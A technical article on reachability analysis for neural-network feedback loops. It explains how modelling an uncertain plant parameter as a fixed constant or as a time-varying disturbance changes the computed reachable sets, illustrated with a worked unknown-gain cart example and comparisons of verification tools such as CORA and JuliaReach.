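# Constant unknown parameters versus time-varying disturbances in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

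## Two models of an uncertain plant and the reachable sets they define

Reachability analysis computes every state that a moving system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove safety, for example by showing that every position a car can reach lies within its lane. For decades the controllers in such proofs were ordinary formulas, but researchers now attempt the same proofs for machines controlled by neural networks.

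Engineers often know a machine's mass, friction or motor strength only to within a range. They can model such a quantity as an unknown constant in that range, or as a disturbance that may take a new value in the range at every moment. The choice changes the reachable set and therefore what they can prove.

### The loop and its reachable sets

The *plant* is the physical system as its equations describe it. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with the control input, determine what it does next. In a *neural feedback loop*, a term from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), a neural network computes the control input from the measured state. That input changes the plant's state, the new state goes back into the network, and the cycle repeats.

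*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition among verification tools, describes a small loop of this kind. The plant is an inverted pendulum, a ball of mass 0.5 on a massless beam of length 0.5, and its state is its angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. Every 0.05 time units the network reads the state and sets a torque. The torque stays constant until the next reading (a zero-order hold), while the pendulum moves continuously. The pendulum starts with an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 and an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The task is to prove that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from time 0.5 to time 1.

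A tool can analyze the network and the plant in turn. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, first bounds the network's possible outputs over the current set of states, then follows the plant's equations over one control period with the output held constant.

The *reachable set* at a given time contains all states the loop can be in at that time. When the plant is fully known, the set at time 0 is the set of starting states, and each later set contains the states that one step of the loop produces from the set before it. Everett and colleagues pose the verification problem as checking that the final set lies wholly inside a goal region and that no set along the way touches a region to avoid.

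For a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, computing these sets exactly is intractable. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows the usual pattern. The software takes a box of current states, finds lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the next state that hold for every point in the box, and starts the next step from the box those bounds define.

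If the larger set avoids the obstacle, so does the true reachable set inside it, and the proof holds. An overlap between the larger set and the obstacle is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach the overlapping states. The amount by which a set exceeds what the real system can reach is its *conservatism*, and too much of it prevents the analysis from proving true properties.

Simulation has the opposite defect, because it can miss states that the machine can reach. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, draw starting states, parameters and disturbances at random, simulate each draw, and take the convex hull of the end points (the smallest convex set that contains them). They prove that this hull converges to the hull of the true reachable set as the number of draws grows, but with any finite number it may leave out some reachable states.

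A guarantee is *sound* if it holds for every behavior the real system can show. A tool may enclose every state the equations allow, but if the equations rule out something the real system does, the guarantee does not carry over to that system. Modeling an uncertain parameter incorrectly is one way this can happen.

### One value for the run, or a new one at every step

Lew and Pavone have in mind planning problems such as flying a quadrotor with a payload of uncertain mass through severe wind. The payload's mass normally stays constant during the flight, but the wind can change unpredictably from one second to the next. Their general equation can represent the mass as a constant parameter θ and the wind as a disturbance w(k) that may vary with the time step k.

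An uncertain mass in the pendulum would act mostly as an uncertain actuator gain, because the equation for the angular acceleration multiplies torque by 1/(mL²), where m is the mass and L the length. With both at 0.5, this factor is 8. If the mass could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the factor could range from about 6.7 to 10, and the same command from the network would turn the pendulum more or less sharply.

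To compare the two models, leave the wind out and let f stand for one step of the whole loop, network included:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), θ)

Write X₀ for the set of starting states and Θ for the range of the parameter. In the *constant-parameter model*, someone picks one θ from Θ before the run begins and nobody touches it afterwards. The reachable set after k steps is

C(k) = { x(k) : x(0) ∈ X₀, θ ∈ Θ, and x(j+1) = f(x(j), θ) for j = 0, …, k−1 }

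In the *varying-parameter model*, someone picks a fresh value at every step, with no regard to earlier picks:

V(k) = { x(k) : x(0) ∈ X₀, θ(0), …, θ(k−1) ∈ Θ, and x(j+1) = f(x(j), θ(j)) for j = 0, …, k−1 }

C(k) always lies inside V(k). Each state in C(k) can be reached from some starting state with a single constant θ. The varying model allows the sequence θ, θ, …, θ, which leads from the same start to the same state, so that state is also in V(k). After one step the two sets are equal, because the loop has used only one value of the parameter.

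Because C(k) is contained in V(k), a safety property that holds on all of V(k) also holds on all of C(k). A proof under the varying model therefore covers a constant parameter too, but a proof under the constant model does not cover a parameter that changes, such as the mass of a vehicle that burns fuel. Some properties hold on C(k) but fail on V(k). For a machine whose parameter is truly constant, the extra states in V(k) only add conservatism, which a better algorithm cannot remove because it comes from the model.

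### Why the previous set of states is enough for one model only

Lew and Pavone show the difference with a very simple system, x(k+1) = θ·x(k), where θ is either 1 or 2 and x(0) = 1. If θ is constant, there are two possible runs. The state stays at 1 when θ = 1, and goes to 2 and then 4 when θ = 2, so the reachable set after two steps is {1, 4}. If θ can change at each step, there are four possible runs. The two that use both values end at 2, so the reachable set is {1, 2, 4}. The gap widens with more steps. After ten steps, the constant model still has only two reachable states, 1 and 1,024, while the time-varying model has eleven, the powers of two from 1 to 1,024.

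The varying set has a computational convenience. One can get it from the set before it, without knowing anything else about the past:

V(k+1) = { f(x, θ) : x ∈ V(k), θ ∈ Θ }

This is because some sequence of parameter values leads to each state in V(k), and the varying model allows any value to follow that sequence. In the example, V(1) is {1, 2}. Multiplying each member by each value of θ gives {1, 2, 4}, which is V(2).

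Under the constant model, the same operation gives the wrong result. The set after one step is again {1, 2}, but each state must continue with the θ that produced it, which is θ = 1 for state 1 and θ = 2 for state 2. Multiplying 1 by 2, or 2 by 1, mixes two different plants. We cannot exclude these products from the set {1, 2} alone, because it does not record which θ produced each state.

No procedure can recover the right answer from the set {1, 2} alone. Consider a second loop with the same rule and the same two values of θ, again constant, but with two possible starting states, 1 and 2. Either start can go with either θ, so after one step this loop can be at 1, 2 or 4, whereas the original loop goes from {1, 2} to {1, 4}. The current states, the rule and the range of θ are the same in both, so a procedure that uses only these must give the same answer for both loops, and that answer is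 wrong for at least one of them.

Running the recursion separately for each value of θ and taking the union of the results at the end does work. Two values take two runs, but if θ can be any number in an interval, there are infinitely many values, and one has to cut the interval into small pieces or find a way to carry θ along with the state.

According to Lew and Pavone, many published methods apply the one-step recursion and accept the larger set. They single out Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds reachable sets by solving a partial differential equation over the space of states. They argue that it cannot handle a parameter that links different moments of the run, because it relies on dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time from the current state. This seems right when the state is only the plant's own. Adding θ as an extra coordinate that never changes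 gives the *augmented state*, which again contains everything the next step depends on. The objection then becomes that the extra dimension requires more computation.

In the {1, 2} example, the smallest interval containing {1, 4} is [1, 4], which is also the smallest interval containing {1, 2, 4}. Most tools return intervals, boxes or other convex sets, so they would give the same answer under both models. The sampling method of Lew and Pavone would too, in the limit, because it returns convex hulls. The example proves that the two reachable sets differ, but they differ only at 2, which lies between the endpoints, and safety limits usually concern the endpoints.

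### The unknown-gain loop

In the following loop the ends differ too, and it is small enough to work out by hand:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k), with b in [0.5, 1.5] and x(0) = 1

For example, x could be a cart's distance from its target and u the move the controller commands. The actuator delivers b times that move, where b is between 0.5 and 1.5. The equation also fits a zero-order hold, because a cart with velocity b·u moves by exactly b·u when the network holds u constant for one time unit.

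The controller is a network with two hidden neurons of the most common type, the *ReLU*, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). One neuron computes relu(x), the other computes relu(−x), and the output layer combines them:

u = −relu(x) + relu(−x)

If x is zero or positive, then relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, so u = −x. If x is negative, then relu(x) = 0 and relu(−x) = −x, so again u = −x. The network orders the cart to move back by exactly its distance from the mark. Nobody needs a neural network for that, but it is a genuine ReLU controller, and its closed loop reduces to one line:

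x(k+1) = x(k) − b·x(k) = (1 − b)·x(k)

The cart reaches its target in one step when the actuator is perfect (b = 1). If b can take any value in [0.5, 1.5], the factor 1 − b can take any value in [−0.5, 0.5].

After one step x(1) = 1 − b, and both models give the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. In the second step they part. Under the constant model the cart multiplies by the same factor again, so x(2) = (1 − b)². A square cannot be negative, and the reachable set is [0, 0.25]. Under the varying model x(2) = (1 − b(0))·(1 − b(1)), a product of two numbers that each range freely over [−0.5, 0.5], and the reachable set is [−0.25, 0.25]. The extreme cases show where the new half of the interval comes from:

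| Gain in step 1 | Gain in step 2 | x(1) | x(2) | Model that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | both |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | both |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | varying only |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | varying only |

A weak actuator leaves the cart short of zero on both moves, while a strong one makes it overshoot zero and then overshoot back. Either way, after two moves the cart is at zero or on the side where it started. It can end on the opposite side only if it stops short on one move and overshoots on the other, which requires the actuator's strength to change between moves.

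Suppose there is a wall just past x = −0.1 and the engineer wants to prove that x(2) is at least −0.1. This follows immediately from the constant model, where the smallest possible value of x(2) is 0. The third row of the table is a counterexample under the varying model, so finer boxes or more computing time would not help. If the real actuator's gain is constant, the cart is safe, but the engineer cannot prove it using the varying model.

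Even when the starting state is known exactly, the state at step 2 does not determine the gain. The value x(2) = 0.16 can come only from a constant gain of b = 0.6 or b = 1.4, and the next state is then 0.064 or −0.064, respectively. The one-step recursion applies every gain to every state, so it maps 0.16 to the whole interval [−0.08, 0.08].

The same two gains show why a few simulations are not proof. A test engineer who tried only b = 0.6 and b = 1.4 would find x(2) = 0.16 both times, and might conclude that the gain does not affect where the cart ends up.

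### How tools name the choice

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis from the Technical University of Munich, makes the choice explicit, as Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues explain in its *Manual* for the 2026 version. A user who defines a plant with uncertain parameters adds the word "constParam" for parameters that are constant over time or "varParam" for parameters that vary. For linear plants the constant case reads ẋ = A(p)x + B(p)u with one p from a set P, and in the varying case the matrices A(t) and B(t) depend on time and may move within their sets. (Readers who look up the definition on CORA's web page, *Reachability Analysis for Continuous Systems*, will find the words "fixed parameters" in front of both formulas. The second is evidently a slip.)

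CORA assumes constant parameters unless the user specifies otherwise. This is less cautious than assuming time-varying parameters, because it yields a smaller reachable set, and the resulting guarantee does not cover a parameter that drifts. CORA also accepts neural controllers that update once per sampling period. The plant can belong to any of CORA's continuous-time system classes, so users can choose either assumption for neural feedback loops too.

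Constant and time-varying parameters can require different mathematics. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) starts with constant parameters. For a fixed matrix A and no input, the state at time t is the matrix exponential e^(At) times the starting state, so the method has to enclose e^(At) for every possible A. If A changes during the run, a single exponential of this kind generally doesn't describe the motion. The extension to varying parameters therefore replaces e^(At) with an enclosure of all the matrices that a changing A could produce, and leaves the rest of the algorithm mostly unchanged.

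The ARCH competition, named after a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, sorts inputs in a similar way. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of input for linear plants: precisely known, uncertain but constant over time, and uncertain and time-varying. An input is added to the state equation, while a gain multiplies something in it, but an uncertain value of either can be constant or vary over time.

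One of their benchmarks has a version with a constant uncertain force and a version with a time-varying one. The force, between 9,900 and 10,100, pulls on the free end of a clamped beam, and the tools must show that the velocity at a point 70% of the way along the beam stays below 76. For the largest model, with 2,000 state variables, CORA needed 37 seconds with a constant force and 68 seconds with a varying one. JuliaReach, a toolbox in the Julia language, needed under 4 seconds with the constant force and 869 seconds with the varying one, for which it used time steps 900 times shorter. With the one-step recursion for V(k), a tool does not have to keep track of the parameter, but the varying model can still take much longer to analyze.

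According to the same report, some tools let a "varying" input change only at fixed points in time because they cannot handle changes at arbitrary moments. This restriction generally gives a smaller reachable set. For the unknown-gain loop, it makes no difference at the sampling instants, because if b varies during a control period while u is constant, the cart moves by u times the average of b, which still lies in [0.5, 1.5].

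A tool may also support only one of the two models. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) covers nonlinear plants, including a car that must follow a planned path without a collision. The benchmark lets disturbances to the car's steering and acceleration change arbitrarily over time, within ±0.02 and ±0.3 respectively. JuliaReach does not support time-varying disturbances, so its developers entered them as unknown constants. The results table lists the benchmark as verified for JuliaReach, CORA and DynIbex, a library for guaranteed numerical integration. The notes on settings disclose the substitution, but JuliaReach solved an easier problem, because the reachable set for constant disturbances lies inside the set for time-varying ones and a proof about the smaller set does not cover the rest of the larger one.

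The issue rarely arises in the competition's neural-network category, because the plants have exact parameters. For example, the pendulum's mass is 0.5 and the quadrotor's is 1.4. Apart from uncertain starting states, Sasaki and colleagues list only two benchmarks with any uncertainty in the plant. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the pilot may choose an acceleration from a short list at each step, which is a varying-parameter model with a handful of values. In a simple car model, an error w of at most 0.0001 is added to the acceleration. The benchmark's definition gives the range of w but doesn't specify whether w may change during the run.

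## Adding the unknown constant to the state, and how computations lose track of it

A set of plant states does not record which θ produced each state, but a set of augmented states z = (x, θ) does. These pairs follow the rule

x(k+1) = f(x(k), θ(k))

θ(k+1) = θ(k)

from the starting set X₀ × Θ, which contains every combination of a starting state and a parameter value. In continuous time the second line becomes θ̇ = 0. Let F stand for both lines together and Z(k) for the set of pairs the loop can reach after k steps. Then Z(k+1) = F(Z(k)), and deleting θ from every pair in Z(k) leaves exactly C(k).

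In the system x(k+1) = θ·x(k) with θ equal to 1 or 2, the pairs (x, θ) start at (1, 1) and (1, 2), move to (1, 1) and (2, 2), and then to (1, 1) and (4, 2). Deleting θ from the last two pairs gives the correct states, {1, 4}. The comparison loop starts at the same states {1, 2} that the first loop reaches after one step, but with four pairs instead of two, so a procedure that works on pairs can return different answers for the two loops.

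The network's output must still depend only on x. In CORA the network receives the plant's whole state, so adding θ to the state also requires adding a column of zeros to the network's first weight matrix. For the unknown-gain loop, the two hidden neurons then have input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so b has no effect on the command.

Augmentation also makes the equations harder, because a plant that is linear for each fixed θ becomes nonlinear once θ is a state that multiplies another variable. In CORA's manual, Althoff and colleagues offer the extra state as an alternative to the dedicated "constParam" setting, and they write that nobody has yet thoroughly investigated which works better. For strongly nonlinear plants, the manual recommends an algorithm based on polynomials. Under "constParam", that algorithm accepts only a single parameter value, not a range, which is a clear reason to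 prefer the extra state.

### Hamilton–Jacobi methods with one more coordinate

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies dynamic programming to constant unknown parameters by treating them as "virtual" states with zero dynamics, despite Lew and Pavone's objection that dynamic programming cannot handle a parameter that links different moments of a run. The paper's Hamilton–Jacobi method works backward from the unsafe region and assigns each state a value, which is the system's smallest future distance to that region under the worst disturbance. The states with a value of zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the system may enter the unsafe region. Because θ is now part of the state, the value depends on both x and θ, and the starting set is safe if no pair in X₀ × Θ lies in the tube.

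The usual solver stores these values on a grid, so time and memory grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. At 100 points per coordinate, the pendulum needs 10,000 grid points. Adding an uncertain mass raises this to 1 million, and adding an uncertain friction coefficient as well raises it to 100 million. Because θ never changes, the equation for one value of θ does not involve the solution for any other, so a solver can avoid the extra memory by working through the values one at a time. The running time still grows a hundredfold per parameter, and a guarantee for values of θ between the grid points needs a separate error bound.

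Borquez and colleagues replace the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation. In a collision-avoidance problem with three state coordinates and one parameter (the evading vehicle's maximum turning rate), training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card, hardly longer than without the parameter. The method is less rigorous, however, because the trained network only approximates the tube and may leave out some dangerous states.

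Borquez and colleagues let the controller choose the best response to the current parameter. If the parameter is an unknown constant θ that the controller cannot measure, this method makes the tube too small, because it assumes a different ideal controller for each θ. A fixed neural controller avoids this problem because its control law is already set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) substitutes the controller into the plant's equations, so that only disturbances and errors in the measured state remain free. For a neural controller, it bounds the output at each state separately, over the measurement errors possible there. Since each bound applies to one state, adding θ as a coordinate would not mix plants with different values of θ. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft taxis at a fixed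 5 meters per second. If the speed were known only to within a range, it would become a fourth coordinate with derivative zero.

### Why boxes gain nothing from the extra coordinate

Grids require too much computation beyond a few coordinates, so most tools for neural feedback loops enclose the reachable set in a simple shape and propagate that shape forward in time. If the shape is a box, adding the unknown constant as an extra coordinate does not help.

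Suppose X₀ and Θ are boxes and a tool encloses each new set of pairs in the smallest possible box. Then at every step the x-part of that box equals the box the same tool would compute for the varying-parameter model.

The proof is by induction. Both computations start with X₀. Assume that both have the same box X for the state after k steps. The augmented computation then has the box X × Θ, since the range of θ is still Θ. This box pairs every x in X with every θ in Θ, so the set of next values of x is { f(x, θ) : x ∈ X, θ ∈ Θ }. The varying-parameter recursion also applies every θ to every x, so it gets the same set. Both computations then take the smallest box around this set, so they agree after k+1 steps.

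The proof depends mainly on the tool storing the x-part and the θ-part separately and allowing every combination, so it isn't limited to boxes. Even an exact X of any shape, if stored as X × Θ, would produce the states of the varying model at the next step. This is an instance of *dependency loss*, which means that the computed set no longer contains the information that two quantities in it depend on the same unknown number.

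Since the boxes contain all of V(k), a discrete-time safety proof that uses them also holds if the parameter changes from step to step, even if the engineer entered it as a constant.

Dependency loss is an old problem in interval arithmetic. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss illustrate it in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs* with the expression ab + a, where a lies in [−2, −1] and b in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 1] because it lets the two copies of a take different values. Writing the expression as a(b + 1) gives the exact range, [−4, 0], because interval arithmetic is exact when each variable occurs only once.

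Each step of the unknown-gain loop passes this test because (1 − b)·x contains b and x once each. But over four steps b occurs four times, and a box computation treats the four copies as separate numbers.

### The unknown-gain loop to step 4

After one step, x(1) = 1 − b, so the true set of pairs (x, b) is a line segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5). The smallest box around it is a full square, which also contains the corner (0.5, 1.5). This corner represents a cart that fell short of its target because its actuator was weak, but whose actuator is now strong. The next step from there gives x(2) = −0.25, which no constant gain can produce at that step.

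To see how other set shapes do, write 1 − b = α/2, where α can be any number from −1 to 1. Assume for now that the tool handles the controller exactly, so that x(k+1) = (α/2)·x(k). Under a constant gain the state is a power of α/2:

x(1) = α/2, x(2) = α²/4, x(3) = α³/8, x(4) = α⁴/16

A tool that stores the state as a polynomial in α keeps these formulas. Since α⁴ lies between 0 and 1, x(4) lies in [0, 0.0625], which is the true set.

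A *zonotope* is a simpler and very common shape. It consists of a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. For the pair (x, b) this allows x to depend on α in a straight line, as it does after one step, but a zonotope cannot contain α². The tool has to replace such a product with a new factor that is independent of all the others. In step 2, α² lies between 0 and 1, so the tool writes it as 1/2 + β₁/2, with β₁ anywhere in [−1, 1]:

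x(2) = 1/8 + β₁/8

The range [0, 0.25] is still right, but nothing in the formula connects x(2) to the gain any more. The next step multiplies by α/2 and produces the product αβ₁, which the tool replaces with β₂:

x(3) = α/16 + β₂/16

Another multiplication gives α²/32 + αβ₂/32. The tool again writes α² as 1/2 + β₃/2 and replaces αβ₂ with β₄:

x(4) = 1/64 + β₃/64 + β₄/32

The range is now [−0.03125, 0.0625], which reaches half as far below zero as the varying-parameter set. The error comes from αβ₂, which equals α²(2α² − 1) in the real loop and so never falls below −1/8, while the independent β₄ can go down to −1.

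| Step | True set for a constant gain, and polynomials in α | Zonotopes with a new factor for each product | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−0.125, 0.125] |
| 4 | [0, 0.0625] | [−0.03125, 0.0625] | [−0.0625, 0.0625] |

The boxes give the varying-parameter sets, as the proof requires. The zonotopes approach those sets, containing half of the false negative part at step 4, three quarters at step 6 and seven eighths at step 8. A zonotope tool that looks accurate over a few steps may therefore lose almost all the benefit of a constant parameter later in the run.

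Polynomials have limits too, because tools cap their degree, which in this example grows by one at every step. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines a *Taylor model*, one common format, as a polynomial plus a remainder interval that covers the error. With a cap at degree 3, the term α⁴/16 goes into the remainder at step 4 as the interval [0, 0.0625], which is still its exact range. Over the next two steps, the computation multiplies this interval by α/2 twice, each time treating it as unrelated to α, and gets the full interval for a varying parameter, [−0.015625, 0.015625].

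Even a complete polynomial gives loose bounds if the tool evaluates it badly. For example, (1 − b)⁴ expands to 1 − 4b + 6b² − 4b³ + b⁴. If a program bounds each term separately over [0.5, 1.5] and adds the results, it returns about [−16.9, 17.1], because this discards the fact that every term uses the same b. Centering the range first, as the substitution with α does, avoids the problem here.

### Linear plants: one matrix within a step, another in the next

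For a linear plant ẋ = Ax, the uncertain constant is the matrix A. Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg, in *Analyzing Reachability of Linear Dynamic Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, compute a set M(r) that contains the matrix exponential e^(Ar) for every possible A, where r is the length of one time step. They expand the exponential as the series I + Ar + (Ar)²/2 + … and use the same A in all terms through the second power. The square of an uncertain factor lies in the interval [0, 1], which they rewrite as 1/2 plus or minus 1/2, as above. From the third power on, where the terms are small for typical step lengths, they let each copy of A vary separately.

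Their algorithm then moves from one time step to the next by multiplying by the whole of M(r) again:

R(k) = M(r)·R(k−1) + P₀

where P₀ covers the effect of the inputs. A state that one matrix A₁ produced in the first step thus meets every other matrix A₂ in the second. The problem statement says that A is constant, but the computed sets also cover a plant whose matrix jumps at the end of each step.

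Whether this matters depends on the plant. With a single state, e^(a₁r)·e^(a₂r) equals e^(a·2r), where a is the average of a₁ and a₂. That average lies in the same range, so a constant parameter could give the same product. With several states, a₁ and a₂ become matrices, which generally do not commute, and the product usually does not equal e^(A·2r) for any single allowed matrix A.

The earlier method of Althoff, Stursberg and Buss avoids the repeated multiplication when there are no inputs. For the k-th time interval, it encloses e^(Akr), the exponential for the whole elapsed time, and applies it once to the set for the first interval. This keeps A the same over k steps. However, the series needs more terms to cover the longer time, and interval arithmetic loses the dependency in the higher powers. A program can compute the exact bounds on the square of an interval matrix efficiently, but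 doing so for the cube is NP-hard, so no efficient method probably exists.

Over one short step the loss is slight. In their example each entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is uncertain by ±0.1 and the step lasts 0.04. The computed range for the top left entry of the exponential is at most 3 percent wider than the true one. The damage comes from chaining many steps. (The paper also allows A to change over time and writes the solution as the exponential of the integral of A(t). That formula is correct when the matrices at different times commute and generally wrong otherwise, so one should rely on the method only for a constant A.)

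*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* describes a better representation, which makes it possible to go step by step and still use the same matrix throughout. A *polynomial zonotope* is a zonotope that may also contain products and powers of its factors. Each factor has an identifying number, and the program compares these numbers when it multiplies the set of matrices by the current set of states. If the factor α from the matrix already occurs in the state, the program adds the exponents, so α times α becomes α². Multiplying k times by the set of matrices then gives exactly the states A^k·x, with the same A in every multiplication.

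This bookkeeping would be wrong for a varying parameter, because the factor in the second step is a different unknown. In that case, the program gives the matrix factors new numbers before it multiplies again. In the unknown-gain loop, keeping the same number gives x(2) = α²/4, with the interval [0, 0.25], while using a new number gives a product of two separate factors, with the interval [−0.25, 0.25].

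The list of generators grows with every multiplication, so the algorithm has to shorten it at each step. This *order reduction* encloses the set in one with fewer generators by merging terms, some of which may have contained α. The merged terms become independent generators, whose factors occur nowhere else. The paper suggests turning large independent generators back into ordinary ones with numbered factors. This improves accuracy in later steps but cannot restore the connection to α, because the factors get new numbers. CORA users set the permitted number of generators per dimension with the option "zonotopeOrder". A low value shortens the computation but can cause a constant parameter to be treated almost like a time-varying one.

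### What happens to the constant in a neural feedback loop

The discussion so far has treated the controller as exact. Real tools lose most of the information at the network, because they usually pass only bounds on its output to the plant.

In the second step of the unknown-gain loop, the output u = −x(1) ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose the tool stores the relation x(1) = 1 − b perfectly but treats u as any number in that interval. Then

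x(2) = (1 − b) + b·u

runs from −1.25 (at b = 1.5 and u = −0.5) to 0.75 (at b = 0.5 and u = 0.5). The true interval is [0, 0.25], and even the varying-parameter model allows only [−0.25, 0.25]. If the tool loses the relation between x(1) and b as well, the interval grows to [−1.25, 1.25], and from then on it becomes 2.5 times wider at every step, although the real cart converges to its target. The lost connection between state and command does more harm here than a changing gain.

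*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) identifies preserving the dependencies between plant and controller at every time step as a key challenge for verification tools. Wang and colleagues sort existing tools by how they handle these dependencies. One group, which computes only the range of the reachable set, includes the toolboxes NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO, as well as the network verifier α,β-CROWN combined with Flow*, a program that encloses the motion of the plant in Taylor models. The other group, Verisig 2.0 and their own POLAR-Express, expresses the current state as a Taylor model in terms of the initial state and propagates it through the network layer by layer.

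This classification says nothing directly about uncertain parameters, but it carries over. In the augmented system θ is one of the coordinates of the initial state. A tool that expresses the current state through the initial state therefore also expresses it through θ, up to the remainder. With the other tools, more depends on the details:

- **Flow\* with α,β-CROWN.** Flow* can follow the dependence on θ while the plant moves, but the network's output arrives as an interval. This is the situation in the calculation that gave [−1.25, 0.75].
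- **JuliaReach.** It uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. According to *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), it loses dependencies when it encloses the first in the second. A zonotope can still store a straight-line relation between x and θ, but it loses curved ones such as x(2) = (1 − b)².
- **NNV.** Its discrete-time plants have to be linear, and an unknown gain that multiplies the control input is not linear once the gain is a state. The user has to choose a continuous-time plant, for which NNV calls CORA.
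- **CORA.** Its polynomial zonotopes can store curved relations. Wang and colleagues still count it among the range-only tools, because the factors of a polynomial zonotope are not the variables of the initial state. The numbered factors described above could serve the same purpose for θ, provided that the factor belonging to θ survives every order reduction and every pass through the network.

It is hard to say which approach works best for a constant parameter. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* reports that its method was significantly faster than the others on all but two benchmarks, and attributes the weakness of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR (the predecessor of POLAR-Express) to rapidly growing remainders. A year later, Wang and colleagues report the tightest sets and the best running times for POLAR-Express. Each comparison was made by the developers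 of one of the tools compared, so the only safe way to choose a tool for a loop with an uncertain constant is to test the tools on that loop.

Keeping every polynomial does not help if the tool approximates the network too coarsely. After one step of the unknown-gain loop, the cart may be on either side of zero, so each ReLU neuron may be on or off. A common approximation encloses relu(x) on [−0.5, 0.5] between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.25, and treats relu(−x) the same way. In the real network, the two neurons always deviate from their lower lines by the same amount, and these deviations cancel in u. A tool that treats the deviations as independent obtains u = −x plus an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Even if it stores b exactly, its interval for x(2) is about [−0.27, 0.63]. This is again wider than the exact set for a varying gain, so a user who compares runs of the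 two models may mostly see the network's approximation error and little of the difference between the models.

### Cutting the range into cells

A cruder method works with any tool, including one that uses boxes. The user divides Θ into cells, analyzes the whole run separately with each cell as the parameter range, and takes the union of the results. This is sound for a constant parameter because its real value stays in one cell throughout the run.

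In the unknown-gain loop, boxes can be computed separately for the two cells [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. In the first cell, the factor 1 − b lies in [0, 0.5], and the boxes are [0, 0.5], [0, 0.25], [0, 0.125] and [0, 0.0625]. In the second, it lies in [−0.5, 0], so the boxes alternate between the two sides of zero: [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.25], [−0.125, 0] and [0, 0.0625]. Their union at step 4 is [0, 0.0625], which is exact, while boxes on the whole range give an interval twice as wide. Within each cell, the sign of x is also known at every step, so each of the network's ReLUs is either on or off and needs no approximation.

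Cutting at b = 1 was a convenient choice that relied on knowing the answer. With three equal cells, one straddles b = 1, so the factor can have either sign there and the union becomes [−0.0008, 0.0625]. With any odd number m of equal cells, the false part extends down to −0.0625/m⁴, so it shrinks quickly as m grows. However, ten cells for each of three parameters already require 1,000 runs, although these can all be done in parallel.

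Once θ is part of the state, a tool that can split its initial set does the same thing automatically. The user should check that it splits along θ, because if it splits only along x, each cell still combines every θ with every x in that cell.

If the parameter can vary, the method is unsound, because each run covers only a parameter that stays in that run's cell. A gain of 0.5 in the first step and 1.5 in the second takes the cart to −0.25, which is outside [0, 0.25], the union of the two cells' reachable sets at step 2. To cover such changes, the analysis would have to propagate each cell's set using the parameter values of every cell at every step, and with boxes this gives the varying-parameter sets again.

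Following only the extreme values of a parameter can miss reachable states, even when the parameter is constant. With gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the cart is at 0.25 after two steps in both cases, but a perfect actuator takes it to 0. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* mentions a method for discrete-time linear plants that takes the convex hull of the sets for all extreme values at each time step. In the unknown-gain loop, this method includes every reachable state if each step starts from the previous hull. The hull after one step is [−0.5, 0.5], and multiplying it by 0.5 and by −0.5 gives [−0.25, 0.25] after the second step. This interval is the reachable set for a varying gain, however, because both extreme gains were applied to the whole first hull.

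The same paper describes a more elaborate use of a grid, which covers both the parameter range and the time span. The method solves the equations at the grid points, interpolates linearly between them, and refines the grid until the interpolation is accurate enough. It then enlarges the result to cover the remaining error, so that a finite set of solutions is enough to give a guarantee.

### Sampling the constant

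Simulation keeps the dependency without an extra coordinate for θ. The algorithm of Lew and Pavone draws one θ at the start of each simulated run and uses it at every step, but draws a new disturbance value at each step. The network runs without approximation. The convergence proof requires only that every part of the reachable set have some chance of being sampled.

This does not give an over-approximation with a finite number of runs. Suppose an engineer draws 100 gains uniformly at random from [0.5, 1.5]. There is about a 13 percent chance that none lies within 0.01 of either end. The largest sampled x(4) is then at most 0.0577, below the true maximum of 0.0625.

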